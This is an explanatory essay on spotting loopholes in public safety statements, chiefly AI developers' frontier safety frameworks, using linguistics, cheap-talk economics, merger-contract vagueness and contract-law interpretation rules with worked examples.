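# How to find loopholes in public safety statements before anyone has broken them

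## What counts as a loophole in a safety statement

A safety statement is a public promise, policy, denial or description in which a company or government assures others that it prevents or limits a harm. Drug makers, airlines and ministries have long issued such statements. Since 2024, developers of the most capable AI models have also issued them, in a fairly standard form. After a summit in Seoul that year, twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks, policies on how each will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how these frameworks change between versions, notes that the European Union and California now treat them as a way to hold companies accountable. Their exact wording therefore matters legally as well as for the companies' reputations.

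The ordinary reading of a safety statement is what most of the intended audience takes it to mean. A narrow reading is a defensible interpretation that rules out less. A loophole is a way for the speaker to do something readers thought the statement ruled out and still claim to have kept it. A reader can find loopholes by listing the acts that the ordinary reading forbids and crossing out those that a narrow reading also forbids. The acts left on the list are the loopholes.

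Suppose a company announces, "We will not release a model that poses severe risk without appropriate safeguards." Most readers would probably conclude that nobody outside the company will get a dangerous model until working protections are in place. The company then gives such a model to forty paying customers, with no protections, and calls this a limited preview. When critics object, it replies that "release" means general availability. If people in the industry do use the word that way, the reply is defensible, and the company has used a loophole.

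Cognitive scientists have studied the same behaviour in families. *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning* (Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman, 2021) describes a child whose mother doesn't want to see anything on the floor, so the child heaps the toys on the bed. The researchers propose that people act on a possible but unintended interpretation when their goals conflict with someone else's and openly refusing would have bad consequences for them. In one of their experiments, 55 adults expected a child who found a loophole to get into less trouble than one who simply disobeyed. This may not hold in serious matters, since 360 participants in a later experiment, reported in *Skirting the Sacred*, judged loopholes to be as bad as non-compliance in a moral context. A company with a commercial reason to release a model and a reputational reason to promise caution is in a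 similar position to the child, except that its own staff drafted the statement and may have left the gap on purpose or by accident.

In a plain breach, no defensible reading of the statement permits what the speaker did. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) separates loopholes from breaches of this kind in an audit of airline and retail policies used to test AI agents. Seventeen of the eighteen problems it catalogued were loopholes, where the policy was ambiguous or silent and the official answer was only one of several valid readings. In the remaining case, no reading allowed the official answer. Similarly, if the invented company itself rates a model's risk as severe and puts the model on general sale with no safeguards, it has broken its word under any reading of its statement.

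An honest change of policy involves no evasion, because the company announces that it is withdrawing or loosening the statement before it acts and does not claim afterwards to have kept the old one. Zhu's example is version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework of the AI company Anthropic, which dropped commitments to pause unilaterally and came with a long explanation of why. A wrong forecast involves no evasion either, as when a company says "We expect outside testing to finish by June" and the testers run late. The distinction is unclear only when a company words something under its own control as a prediction ("we expect to keep these safeguards in place").

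The legal scholar Leo Katz disputes the usual view among lawyers that loopholes come from a mismatch between a rule's text and its purpose, which suggests that better drafting would remove them. His *Why What Everybody Thinks About Loopholes Must Be Wrong*, in The Volokh Conspiracy, points out that devout people work around religious commandments without supposing that God drafted them badly. Katz adds that he finds it easier to mislead than to lie, even when there is no law to circumvent. His article *A Theory of Loopholes* (2010) compares loopholes to the way voting rules let someone manipulate the result through the agenda. Readers can find gaps between two readings of a safety statement without settling what causes them, but if Katz is right, longer and more careful texts will still have gaps.

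### Ambiguity, vagueness and implicature

Wording is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings. "We share the model with vetted researchers and companies" may mean that the company vets both groups, or only the researchers. The invented promise has the same kind of structural ambiguity. If "without appropriate safeguards" modifies "release", the company can release severe-risk models once it has added safeguards. If it modifies "poses severe risk", the company has promised never to release models that would be dangerous without safeguards, even with safeguards in place.

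Wording is vague when it has one meaning but no clear boundary. In "We report serious incidents promptly", for example, nobody can say exactly when a report stops being prompt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry quotes the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who called a proposition vague when it is intrinsically uncertain whether the speaker would have regarded some possible state of things as "excluded or allowed". According to the entry, unfamiliar cases are especially likely to be borderline because people do not develop criteria where they see no need for a decision. "Severe risk" fits this description when applied to an AI capability that nobody has yet seen.

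Ambiguity and vagueness also differ in what the speaker can do about them later. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a speaker can resolve an ambiguity by declaring which sense was meant, without leaving literal usage. This doesn't work for a vague word, since nobody can make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it. So the invented company could announce that by "release" it had always meant general availability. But "severe" never had a line for the company to reveal, so it could only draw one, possibly after seeing on which side its new model would fall.

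Some wording is general without being ambiguous or vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) entry gives the example of someone who plans to visit "one of my sisters". The meaning is clear, but the phrase doesn't specify which sister. "Safeguards" is general in the same way, since it covers a filter that blocks dangerous answers and, arguably, a paragraph in the terms of service.

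An implicature is something a listener infers from a statement even though the speaker did not literally say it. For example, a company might be asked whether outside experts tested its new model and answer, "We work closely with outside experts." Most listeners will take this as a yes. In the standard example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to a party and she replies that she has to work. If she does have to work but knows she is going anyway, she has misled him without lying.

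The same entry explains that a speaker can usually cancel an implicature without contradiction, as in "Some athletes smoke. Indeed, all do." This property works as a test. Readers of the invented promise may well infer that the company checks every model for severe risk. If the company added "although we do not check every model", the result would be alarming but consistent, because the company never promised to check.

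### Ten places where a gap can sit

Researchers who study rules have a standard method for dividing them into parts, called the Institutional Grammar. The *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (2020) lists these parts as an actor, a "deontic" such as *must* or *may*, an aim (the action), an object, a context and an "or else" (the sanction). *IG Parser* (Frantz, 2025), an article on software for coding rules this way, gives the example of an officer who must fine and report a violator on learning of a violation. Learning of the violation is the activation condition. The example has no "or else", so an officer who does nothing faces no stated penalty.

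Zhu's scheme for AI frameworks overlaps with this one and lists six aspects of a commitment that can change how it binds: scope, trigger, actor, strength of obligation, scope of disclosure, and consequence. Neither list has a separate entry for who decides whether the speaker has complied or who may rewrite the rule, and both matter a good deal when a company writes the rule for itself. Adding these two, and separating time limits and exceptions from the general context, gives ten places to look for a loophole, and the invented promise has a possible gap at each.

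1. Whom it binds. "We" may mean the company but not its subsidiaries, or a cloud partner that sells access to the same model.

2. Which act. "Release" may leave out previews for chosen customers, use inside the company, or delivery to a government.

3. Which object. "A model" may exclude a compressed or retrained copy. Zhu cites a footnote in OpenAI's framework under which copies derived from a model below its "High" risk threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures.

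4. The trigger, which is the condition that makes a promised action due. Here it is "poses severe risk". Many of the actions in frontier safety frameworks are if-then commitments, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them, so a great deal hangs on the "if". Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up research once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as its example. Zhu found that a later version refers only to "historical rates".

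5. The standard of effort or intent. "Appropriate" safeguards may be safeguards that the company sincerely thought suitable, whether or not they work. The verb matters too. Zhu ranks commitments on a ladder with *must* and *will* at the top, then *intend* and *aim*, then *may* and *consider*, and *recommend* at the bottom.

6. The time limit. There is none. Safeguards that are present on launch day and gone a month later would satisfy a narrow reading.

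7. The exceptions. The sentence contains none, but the full policy behind it might. Version 3.0 of DeepMind's framework lets the company weigh a model's marginal risk relative to competitors when it decides on deployment, a provision that Zhu did not find in version 2.0.

8. Who judges. Somebody has to decide that a risk is severe and a safeguard appropriate, and if the text names nobody, the company decides. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that most of the twelve companies use discretionary language for important actions such as pausing development. These are phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", which leave the decision to the speaker. It was also unclear who had the final say or a veto.

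9. What follows from a breach. The invented company names no consequence. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

10. Who may amend the text. AI laboratories revise their voluntary commitments unilaterally, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes.

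When a company can amend its policy freely, an honest change can be hard to tell from a loophole. Zhu compared successive versions of the frameworks and, where a company had published an account of its revision, checked whether the account disclosed each material change. For 64% of 392 changes, the account left out which commitment had changed, the direction of the change, or both. The figure was 30% when naming the general class of commitment counted as disclosure. Across all the version pairs, including those with no account, three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, and the exact rates are uncertain because language models did the first coding and the reliability checks, and no second person coded the texts independently. Even so, a company that quietly edits its policy in March can say in April that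 it followed its policy, and readers who remember February's version will not know which commitments were weakened or removed.

### Promises, policies, denials and descriptions

The invented sentence is a promise because it commits the speaker to future conduct. Loopholes in promises tend to be in the conditions. For example, the company can say that the risk wasn't severe, or that what it did wasn't a release.

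A policy sets out standing rules and procedures, often at length and with much left to the company's judgement. It can fail even when the company complies with every version, because the company applies whichever version is in force and can change it.

A denial, such as "We have not released a model that poses severe risk," concerns the past or the present. It is often a response to an accusation, and it fails when the speaker denies something narrower than what people were worried about. The company with forty preview customers could issue and defend this denial, and would still be free to release the model the following week.

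A description of present safety, such as "Our models have appropriate safeguards", may be accurate when the company makes it and out of date soon afterwards. Readers infer that the safeguards will stay, but the statement only implies this and doesn't commit the company to keeping them.

Grammar does not always show whether a statement is a commitment or a description. Zhu counts a present-tense statement of practice inside a framework as the strongest kind of commitment, because policy documents use the present tense for standing rules, but excludes reports of a particular past evaluation. "We test every model before release" is therefore a commitment when it appears in a published policy, but an executive who says it in an interview may only be describing current habits. It helps to settle this before looking for gaps, because if the statement is only a description, the lack of any promise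 matters more than the lack of a time limit.

### Reading before any violation

Once a dispute has begun, the speaker has usually stated the narrow reading in its own defence. Before any violation, readers have to work out that reading from the text, what they know of the speaker's incentives, and precedents from the same speaker or others. Open wording makes this harder. Stelling and colleagues warn that discretion and details that companies put off limit what outsiders can assess before risks materialise.

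Before anyone has broken a safety statement, close reading can show that it has a gap, but not how likely the speaker is to use it. Incentives and precedents help in judging that. According to *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025), an agent that successfully exploits a loophole must represent its own goals, infer the other party's, recognise that they conflict, and notice the ambiguity. A gap can exist without any of this, since a tired drafter can leave one and the company may never notice or use it.

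A reviewer can miss a loophole, which leaves people relying on a protection they do not have, or wrongly accuse the speaker of leaving one, either because hardly anyone holds the supposed ordinary reading or because nobody could defend the supposed narrow one. The policy statement on deception from the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, gives an example of a reading too eccentric to count. A few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but an American bakery does not deceive anyone by using the name. When a seller targets a specific audience, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would respond, and more than one response can be reasonable. The same question suits safety statements, but a framework's audience includes engineers, regulators and the general public, who may understand a word like "release" differently.

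Every natural language is vague and ambiguous, so a determined reader can find open wording in any sentence and easily raise a false alarm. Open wording is not always a fault. In Adams on Contract Drafting's *Is It Ever OK Not to Be Clear in a Contract?*, Ken Adams, an authority on contract drafting, defends words like "promptly" and "reasonable" as sometimes the best choice. He condemns planting confusion in order to spring an unexpected interpretation on the other side later. An AI company cannot specify every safeguard for a model it has not built, so the word "appropriate" alone is weak evidence of a loophole. The evidence is stronger when the reader can name a specific act, like the preview for forty customers, that the wording allows but the audience thought was ruled out.

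Readers have to choose how strictly to judge "defensible." A reader who accepts far-fetched narrow readings will miss fewer loopholes but raise more false alarms. False alarms are the less serious error, because a company can often answer one with a clarifying sentence, while a missed loophole may be discovered only after customers have the model.

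## Why speakers leave wording open

In 1984 the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg disputed the common advice that people in organisations should always try to be clear. He argued that they often have conflicting goals, which an open message can serve better than a precise one. He called this strategic ambiguity, using "ambiguity" to include vague and general wording.

Open wording can unite people who disagree, which Eisenberg called "unified diversity". An AI company's engineers, lawyers and sales staff might all endorse "We develop our models responsibly" while disagreeing about every particular launch. Open wording also makes change easier, because managers can reinterpret an open phrase but would have to repeal a precise one. Finally, Eisenberg argued that it tends to protect people in privileged positions, because listeners interpret an open message according to what they already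 think of the speaker. For example, a trusted company gets a generous reading of "appropriate safeguards".

Later researchers found both good and bad effects of open wording. *Strategic ambiguity in communicating public sector change* applies the theory to New Zealand's main science-funding agency and presents open wording as a way to manage competing demands from outside groups. *The Burden of Ambiguity* examines a democratic cooperative where vague job descriptions made key positions unworkable and led to a crisis, but vague bylaws let members reinterpret their goals and make needed changes. Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) contrast the view of ambiguity as a resource with research that treats it as a lasting obstacle to collective action.

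The effect of open wording depends a good deal on who decides what it means afterwards. Members of a cooperative can argue over their own bylaws, but the Institute for Public Relations' *Ambiguous Communication* describes employees who understood an ambiguous message the way their managers told them to. When a company both writes "appropriate" and decides what it means, the public is closer to the position of those employees.

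Drafters may also worry that readers will treat any list as complete. Chung and Fortnow, in *Loopholes*, formalise an argument that some American founders made against adding a Bill of Rights to the Constitution. Under some conditions, a legislator who suspects there are rights he has not thought of does best to list none. Stating that the list is incomplete does not change the result. An AI company that names five dangerous capabilities could similarly suggest that a sixth is acceptable.

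### Cheap talk

A speaker can have any of these motives while wanting the same things as the audience. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies the case where their interests differ. In its model, a speaker who knows a fact sends a message to a listener, who then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call such messages cheap talk when every message is equally easy to send, whether or not it is true.

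Dean (2017) works through a simple version in the lecture slides *Cheap Talk*. The labels and figures used here are invented. A company knows how risky its model is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. A regulator hears the company's message and decides how strict to be, on the same scale. The company wants the strictness to equal the risk, and the regulator wants it to be 0.1 higher.

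The company can't credibly report an exact figure. If the regulator believed such figures, a company with a risk of 0.5 would report 0.4, so that the regulator would add 0.1 and arrive at 0.5. The regulator would expect this and stop believing the figures.

But the company can credibly send one of two rough messages, "moderate" for risks below 0.7 and "high" for risks above it. If the regulator hears "moderate", it knows only that the risk is between 0 and 0.7, so it takes the average, 0.35, and adds 0.1 to set the strictness at 0.45. If it hears "high", it takes the average, 0.85, and sets the strictness at 0.95. A company with a risk of exactly 0.7 is indifferent between the messages because both results are 0.25 away from the strictness it prefers. A company with a lower risk does better with "moderate" and one with a higher risk does better with "high", so neither has a reason to lie.

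Messages grow coarser as the two sides' interests diverge. Under Dean's formula, three messages are possible only when the gap between the two sides' wishes is under one twelfth, and two only when it is under a quarter. Once the gap reaches a quarter, the company cannot tell the regulator anything useful. If the gap were 0.05 instead of 0.1, three messages would be possible, with lines at about 0.53 and 0.87. In the two-message example, the reassuring message is also the vaguer one, since it covers seven tenths of the scale. If the two sides wanted the same thing, the line between those two messages would be in the middle.

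The company in the example speaks roughly because nobody would believe a more precise statement, which is not quite bad faith. Sobel and Crawford show that, under some further assumptions, both sides would prefer the most informative set of messages available if they could choose before the speaker learned the fact. The company loses from coarse messages too, because it often gets a level of strictness that fits its model badly.

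The regulator in the model also knows exactly how the company's interests differ from its own and takes this into account when interpreting each message, so the company misleads nobody. But a loophole requires an audience that reads more into the words than the speaker has committed to. Not all communication is cheap talk, either. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. Safety statements contain both kinds of communication. Outsiders can check whether a company published a test report, but they can hardly check whether its staff thought the safeguards were appropriate.

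### Why merger lawyers choose vague terms

In cheap talk, wording stays coarse when the parties distrust each other. *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* (Choi and Triantis, 2010) argues that two parties may also deliberately choose a vague term because it works better than a precise one.

A material adverse change clause lets a company that has agreed to buy another withdraw if the target's finances, assets or business materially worsen before the sale closes. At least since the attacks of 11 September 2001, commentators have urged lawyers to replace "material" with a number, such as a fixed fall in earnings, but lawyers have mostly not done so.

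Vague contract terms save drafting time. Managers who may have changed jobs before any dispute, and bankers whose pay depends on the deal being signed, have little reason to spend weeks refining a clause. A party that asks for more precision may also look as if it expects a dispute. Choi and Triantis accept that these motives exist but doubt that they are enough to explain vague terms. Pfizer's agreement to buy Wyeth, for example, limited Wyeth's own acquisitions to $50 million each and $200 million in total, yet left the adverse change clause vague. The lawyers who drafted those limits could have put a number in that clause too.

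A number only stands in for what the parties care about. Economists call it a proxy, and a noisy proxy if it is sometimes wrong. A target company's share price may fall because the whole market fell, which would let the buyer withdraw for a reason neither side intended. Or the price may stay steady while the business deteriorates, in which case the buyer could not withdraw.

A vague clause is costly to enforce, and Choi and Triantis argue that this can be an advantage. If the buyer walks away, the seller has to sue to save the deal and pay for the lawsuit before it knows how the court will rule. A seller whose business has deteriorated is less likely to win. At the right level, the cost deters that seller from suing without deterring one with a good case.

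In one numerical example, the target is worth $100 million to the buyer and $80 million to the seller. A shock would halve both values. The seller can prevent it by spending $40 million before closing on things a court cannot easily verify, such as customer relations and staff morale. The spending is worthwhile because it saves the buyer $50 million of value. If the agreed price is $100 million, the parties need a contract that gives the seller a reason to spend the money.

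If the buyer can't leave, the seller gets the full price whether or not it spends the $40 million, so it doesn't spend. Suppose instead that the buyer may leave when some index is low, and that the index is right 75% of the time. If the seller doesn't spend, the index comes out low three times in four, and the parties renegotiate the price down to $50 million. One time in four the seller still collects $100 million, so on average it gets 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 100 = $62.5 million. Spending would leave it with 100 − 40 = $60 million, so it still doesn't spend. The price would have to be above $103.33 million for the seller to do better by spending, and the target is never worth that much to the buyer.

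If a vague clause replaces the index, a dispute has to be settled by a lawsuit that costs each side $25 million, and the court is right only 60% of the time. This is more expensive and less accurate than using the index. A seller that did not spend money to prevent the shock has a 40% chance of winning. Winning would gain it $60 million, which is the price minus the $40 million the damaged business is worth if the seller keeps it. Suing would therefore lose the seller $1 million on average (0.4 × 60 − 25), so it would accept $50 million instead. Preventing the shock would leave it with $60 million, so the seller prevents it.

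| Contract at a price of $100 million | Seller's return if it spends $40 million | Seller's average return if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer has no exit | $60 million | $100 million |
| Exit if the index is low | $60 million | $62.5 million |
| Exit under a vague clause | $60 million | $50 million |

The buyer can work this out in advance, so it will pay $100 million under the vague clause and $50 million under either of the other two contracts.

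The result depends on how the cost of suing compares with the sum at stake. With $60 million at stake and the same court, a seller with a good case expects to win $36 million and one with a bad case $24 million. Both sue if a lawsuit costs less than $24 million, and neither does if it costs more than $36 million. The parties can move the figures into the range where only the seller with a good case sues, for instance by agreeing on a break-up fee or making the loser pay both sides' costs.

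Choi and Triantis show by example that vagueness can be efficient, but they don't establish how often it is. They acknowledge that a vague clause can also embolden a buyer to threaten to back out of a deal without good cause. When the private equity firm Lone Star invoked such a clause against the lender Accredited Home Lenders in 2007, the two settled and the price fell from about $400 million to $295 million. Accredited had just disclosed that it might not survive, so this was probably a fair use of the clause, but a buyer with a weaker case could have tried the same thing.

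### When nobody can sue

Much of this argument fails for a public safety statement. Members of the public did not pay for the promise and usually have no contract to enforce, so they cannot credibly threaten to sue, however little a lawsuit would cost. A regulator may be able to act. California, for example, can fine a large developer that violates its own framework. But the state would first have to prove that a safeguard was not "appropriate", and the fine may be small compared with the profit from an early release.

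Public criticism cannot replace the lawsuit because it has the opposite problem. Anyone can easily accuse a company of breaking its word, whether or not the accusation is sound. The company knows it will face accusations whatever it does, and onlookers learn little from any one of them. The same happens when suing costs less than $24 million and every seller sues.

The parties' positions also differ. In the merger, the seller knows the most about the business, but the buyer is the one who can back out. The seller reveals what it knows by deciding whether to pay for a lawsuit. An AI company knows the most about its model and can also back out of its own commitment. Its critics, who know less, would have to bring the case. Even if they could sue, their willingness to pay would show how confident they were, and that confidence is less informative when they have not seen the test results.

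The point about noisy proxies does apply here. Suppose a company promised never to release a model that scores above 50% on a particular test of biological knowledge. A harmless model might exceed that score by recalling textbooks, and a dangerous one might stay below it because the test missed the relevant skill. A company could reasonably prefer the term "severe risk" to such a number. But it doesn't face the costly lawsuit that deters misuse of a vague term in the merger example, so the public has to rely on the company's own judgement of "severe".

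Merger lawyers also offer a partial remedy. The Pfizer agreement gives Wyeth a general duty to preserve its business, then sets specific limits "without limiting the generality" of that duty. A safety policy could likewise rule out a few acts in plain terms and set a broad standard for everything else. The company would keep its flexibility for unforeseen cases, and readers would have specific commitments to check.

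Wanting a way out of a commitment isn't wrong in itself. The buyer in a merger wants one, but the seller knows this and they set the price accordingly, whereas readers of a safety statement may not know that the speaker has a way out.

### Loopholes as a cheaper way to refuse

A company that no longer wants to keep a promise could withdraw it openly. Cognitive scientists have tried to explain why people use loopholes instead. *Ambivalence by Design* (Qian, Bridgers and colleagues, 2024) gives a computational account based on three factors: conflicting goals, pressure to cooperate, and milder consequences for using a loophole than for refusing openly.

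An earlier sketch by Bridgers and colleagues describes how such a model could work. A listener given an instruction first infers what the speaker wants by asking why anyone would choose those words. The listener then plans what to do and estimates how well it would turn out, giving some weight to the speaker's wishes as well as their own. If doing what the speaker wants looks too unattractive, the listener goes back over the possible meanings, favours the ones that would be useful to them, and acts on one of these despite knowing that the speaker did not intend it.

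*Loopholes*, a later paper from the same group, opens with an example from the Russian revolution of 1917. Officers ordered Cossack cavalry to block a march of mill-workers. The Cossacks did not want to stop the march but could not safely disobey, so they lined up their horses as a barricade and then stayed still while the workers ducked underneath.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company would lose 10 in sales by keeping its promise as most people understand it, 15 in reputation by openly withdrawing it, and 4 by giving forty customers a preview of the model and insisting that this is not a "release". The company chooses the preview. If critics raised the loss from the preview to 15, the company would keep its promise. But if withdrawing the promise meant a loss of only 8, the same criticism would lead the company to withdraw it. Loopholes are therefore most tempting when a promise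 is both expensive to keep and embarrassing to take back, as a widely publicised safety commitment may be.

Using a loophole gets someone into less trouble than refusing, partly because the other side cannot be sure that it was deliberate. Bridgers and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink when both sides know that the instruction was clear to the recipient. A company can hardly claim that it misunderstood its own sentence, but it can claim that the public did. That claim becomes much harder to make once the company has answered a written question about what the sentence means.

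### How much vague wording reveals

Innocent and self-serving motives can produce the same sentence, so a reader has to estimate how much more often one of them does. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 out of 100 companies want an exit from a promise they are about to publish, and 80% of them use vague wording. Of the other companies, 50% also use it, to save time, avoid an internal argument or cover cases they cannot foresee. The vague promises would then come from 16 companies that want an exit and 40 that do not.

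That makes 16 vague statements from companies that want an exit and 40 from companies that don't. The chance that a company with a vague statement wants an exit is therefore 16 in 56, or 29%, which is only nine points higher than before.

The reader then asks the company whether "release" includes a preview for forty customers. Suppose that 70% of the 16 vague companies that want a loophole refuse to say, and 20% of the 40 that don't. About 11 companies in the first group and 8 in the second refuse, so the chance that a company which refuses wants a loophole is now 58%.

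Refusing to answer a narrow question is stronger evidence of a deliberate gap than vague wording is, because most of the innocent reasons for vagueness don't apply. A yes or no takes little drafting, and nobody has to foresee the case because the question describes it. A company that worries about leaving something off a list can answer about one act without giving a list.

Vague wording by itself is thus weak evidence that a speaker wants a way out of a commitment, and it is even weaker where nearly everyone writes vaguely. Suppose 20% of companies want a way out, and 95% of those companies use vague wording, as do 90% of the others. A company that uses vague wording would then have a 21% chance of wanting a way out, up from 20%. AI developers may be close to this case, since most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues reviewed use discretionary language.

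Refusing to make an easy clarification is stronger evidence that a company wants an exit, though an unanswered email does not yet count as a refusal. A refusal can also have an innocent explanation. Lawyers may tell a company never to interpret its policies in public, and an answer may sometimes reveal a security measure or an unannounced product. If half of the companies that don't want an exit refused for such reasons, instead of a fifth, the estimated probability that a refusing company wants one would be 36% instead of 58%. A reader can reduce this uncertainty by asking about a single act that involves no secrets and by checking whether the company answers similar questions about its other policies.

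## What contract law offers a reader of public assurances

Judges have spent centuries deciding what disputed promises mean, and a reader can turn their rules into questions about a safety statement. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, written by an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, is a standard American summary of these rules. Open Casebook's *Interpretation* reprints its main sections on interpretation, with examples. The Restatement gives context more weight than most American states do, so its rules are more useful as questions than as predictions of how a court would decide.

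### Questions from the rules of interpretation

Courts give a word its ordinary meaning unless something points to a different one, and they give technical terms their technical meaning when the deal belongs to that field. In one of the Restatement's examples, a landlord agrees to pay for a restaurant's electricity and the tenant agrees to pay for "gas or fuel used in the preparation of food". "Fuel" doesn't ordinarily include electricity, so the landlord pays to run an electric oven. But if local restaurants use the word to include electricity for cooking, the tenant may have to pay. A reader of a safety statement can ask whether the industry uses a word such as "release" differently from everyone else.

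If the two sides understood a term differently, the outcome may depend on who knew about the difference. Under the Restatement, one side's meaning prevails if that side had no reason to know of the other's meaning, but the other had reason to know of theirs. In Joyner v. Adams, a North Carolina case from 1987, a developer owed extra rent unless he had developed a whole site by a certain date. He had laid water and sewer lines on the last lot but had not put up a building. The landowner thought the developer had to have at least started building, but in the local property trade a lot counted as "developed" once it was ready to build on. The trial judge awarded the landowner $93,695.75, but the appeals court sent the case back because the judge had made no finding on what each side knew of the other's understanding. An AI company that has seen newspapers describe its promise as a ban on all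 outside access has reason to know what the public thinks "release" means.

Courts also read a document as a whole, along with any others from the same transaction, and avoid readings that make part of it useless or unreasonable. In another of the Restatement's examples, a manufacturer owes a royalty of 50 cents per thousand feet of pipe for a yearly output of up to five million feet, and 30 cents for an output above that. Taken literally, these terms would make the royalty $2,000 on four million feet but only $1,800 on six million. Under the sensible reading, the lower rate applies only to the excess over five million feet, so the royalty on six million is $2,800.

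This rule helps separate a defensible narrow reading from a far-fetched one. Suppose the policy containing the invented promise about severe risk also says, "We consult outside experts before any limited release." A limited release is then a kind of release, so the company can hardly claim that "release" means only general availability. Before accepting a narrow reading, a reader should check whether it would make another sentence in the same document nonsensical.

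A definition can settle what a word means, and courts assume that the word keeps that meaning throughout the document. But some definitions rely on words that are just as unclear. In *Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG, et al*, Laster (2018) had to apply a merger agreement that defined "Material Adverse Effect" in several hundred words. Most of them listed exceptions, and the core of the definition was an event that "has a material adverse effect" on the business. A policy that defines severe risk as "a risk of severe harm" is circular in the same way. A reader can check for this by replacing the defined term with its definition and seeing which words are still unclear.

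Many contracts contain an order-of-precedence clause, which sets out which document prevails when two conflict. Without one, courts generally prefer specific terms to general ones, negotiated or added terms to standard-form ones, and express terms to past practice. Suppose a chief executive tells a conference that nobody outside the company will get a model until it is safe, while the company's written policy allows previews. The company will probably rely on the policy, which is more specific. Its record of never having given a preview would not help the reader much either. So it is worth asking which text the company treats as binding, and whether it has put that in writing.

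If two reasonable meanings remain, courts generally prefer the one that works against the party who supplied the words. This rule, contra proferentem, appears in the Restatement sections that Trans-Lex reproduces. The judges in Joyner explained that drafters probably protected their own interests, had more reason to notice doubtful wording, and may have left it obscure on purpose. But they refused to apply the rule because two experienced parties had negotiated the clause and either could have changed it.

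The rule has weakened. Horton's *Flipping the Script* describes states beginning to abandon its strict form even for standard contracts that customers cannot negotiate. Some courts have found a company's own form ambiguous and then refused to let customers sue as a group, because each would need separate evidence. The rule's reasoning still suits public safety statements, since the public has no part in drafting them. If only the speaker could have changed the words, a reader can fairly hold the speaker to the ordinary reading. The reasoning only helps a reader choose between reasonable readings and can't justify an eccentric one.

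American law also implies a duty of good faith in every contract, roughly a duty to be honest and deal fairly in carrying it out. Suppose a company reserves the right to decide whether a risk is severe, then tells its staff to stop testing as soon as a result looks worrying. It has kept to the wording but has not used its judgement honestly. A reader can ask which parts of a statement depend on the speaker's honesty and what would show dishonesty.

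Courts sometimes supply a term that a contract lacks. If a contract sets no deadline for a service, for example, a court will require it within a reasonable time. Nobody does this for a public statement, so readers who assume that safeguards will last as long as the model is on sale should ask the company to say so.

Lawyers call a promise illusory if it binds its maker to nothing. In an Illinois case in the Caselaw Access Project, a rental agreement was to last "as long as desired" by the renters. The court found that they had made no real promise, citing the Restatement's view that words are not a promise if they make performance "entirely optional". Open Casebook contrasts "I'll sell you my car if I mow the lawn tomorrow" with "I will sell you my car if it rains tomorrow". The first is probably illusory because the seller decides whether to mow the lawn, whereas nobody controls the rain.

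A reader can test for an illusory promise, one that commits the speaker to nothing, by trying to describe something the speaker could do that would break it. Nothing would break "We may pause development where we consider it appropriate", since the company could go ahead with any model and still keep its word. Many safety statements fall between an illusory promise and a firm one. "We will pause if our tests show severe risk" commits the company to something, but the company chooses the tests and may choose easy ones.

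### Akorn v. Fresenius

In April 2017 Fresenius, a German healthcare group, agreed to buy the American drug maker Akorn for $34 a share. Akorn's results collapsed in the next quarter, and it went from an operating profit in 2016 to a loss in 2017. Anonymous letter writers then alleged that Akorn was breaking the rules meant to keep drug-testing data reliable. Fresenius cancelled the deal in April 2018, and Akorn sued to make Fresenius complete it.

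Much of *Akorn v. Fresenius* depended on what counted as "material". After eleven weeks of preparation, the two sides brought 1,892 exhibits, 54 depositions and 16 live witnesses to a five-day trial. Vice Chancellor Laster's opinion for Delaware's Court of Chancery is 246 pages long. Adams, in *Some Thoughts on Akorn v. Fresenius*, takes its length as a sign of how expensive and messy disputes over vague words can become.

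Earlier cases had not set a fixed threshold for a material adverse effect. According to a leading treatise, most courts that had considered a fall in profits of 40% or more had found one. But another Delaware judge had declined to find one after a 64% drop in quarterly earnings, while admitting that he was torn. Laster found that Akorn's decline was steep and likely to last, and that its data problems were serious enough on their own to justify cancelling the deal. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the judgment.

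Fresenius had agreed to use Akorn's confidential information only for evaluating, negotiating and executing a transaction, and the parties disagreed even about what "executing" meant. Akorn argued that it meant signing, which would have kept the information out of the later investigation. Laster agreed with Fresenius's lawyers that it also meant carrying out the deal.

In *Mythical Adverse Effect*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Naveen Thomas argues that merger lawyers negotiate the wrong part of material adverse effect clauses. They haggle over the exceptions but never define "material adverse effect", the term on which lawsuits usually depend. When Thomas wrote in 2023, Akorn was the only Delaware case in which a buyer had proved such an effect. A safety policy can likewise contain pages of procedure that apply only once the company decides that a risk is "severe". A reader should therefore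 look first for the undefined word on which the other provisions depend.

Fresenius had a contractual right of reasonable access to Akorn's staff and information, so its lawyers could investigate the letters. The public has no such right against an AI company. Even a reader with a sound interpretation of "severe" may not be able to find out whether the company's own test results met it.

### Who chooses the measure, and who must prove it

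In *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, Scott and Triantis (2006) explain the choice between precise rules and vague standards as a choice about who decides what evidence counts, and when. If a contract calls for a widget weighing ten pounds, the parties have chosen the measure in advance, and a court only has to decide whose evidence about the weight to believe. If it calls for a widget "of merchantable quality", the court must first decide whether weight or anything else is evidence of quality, and how much each should count.

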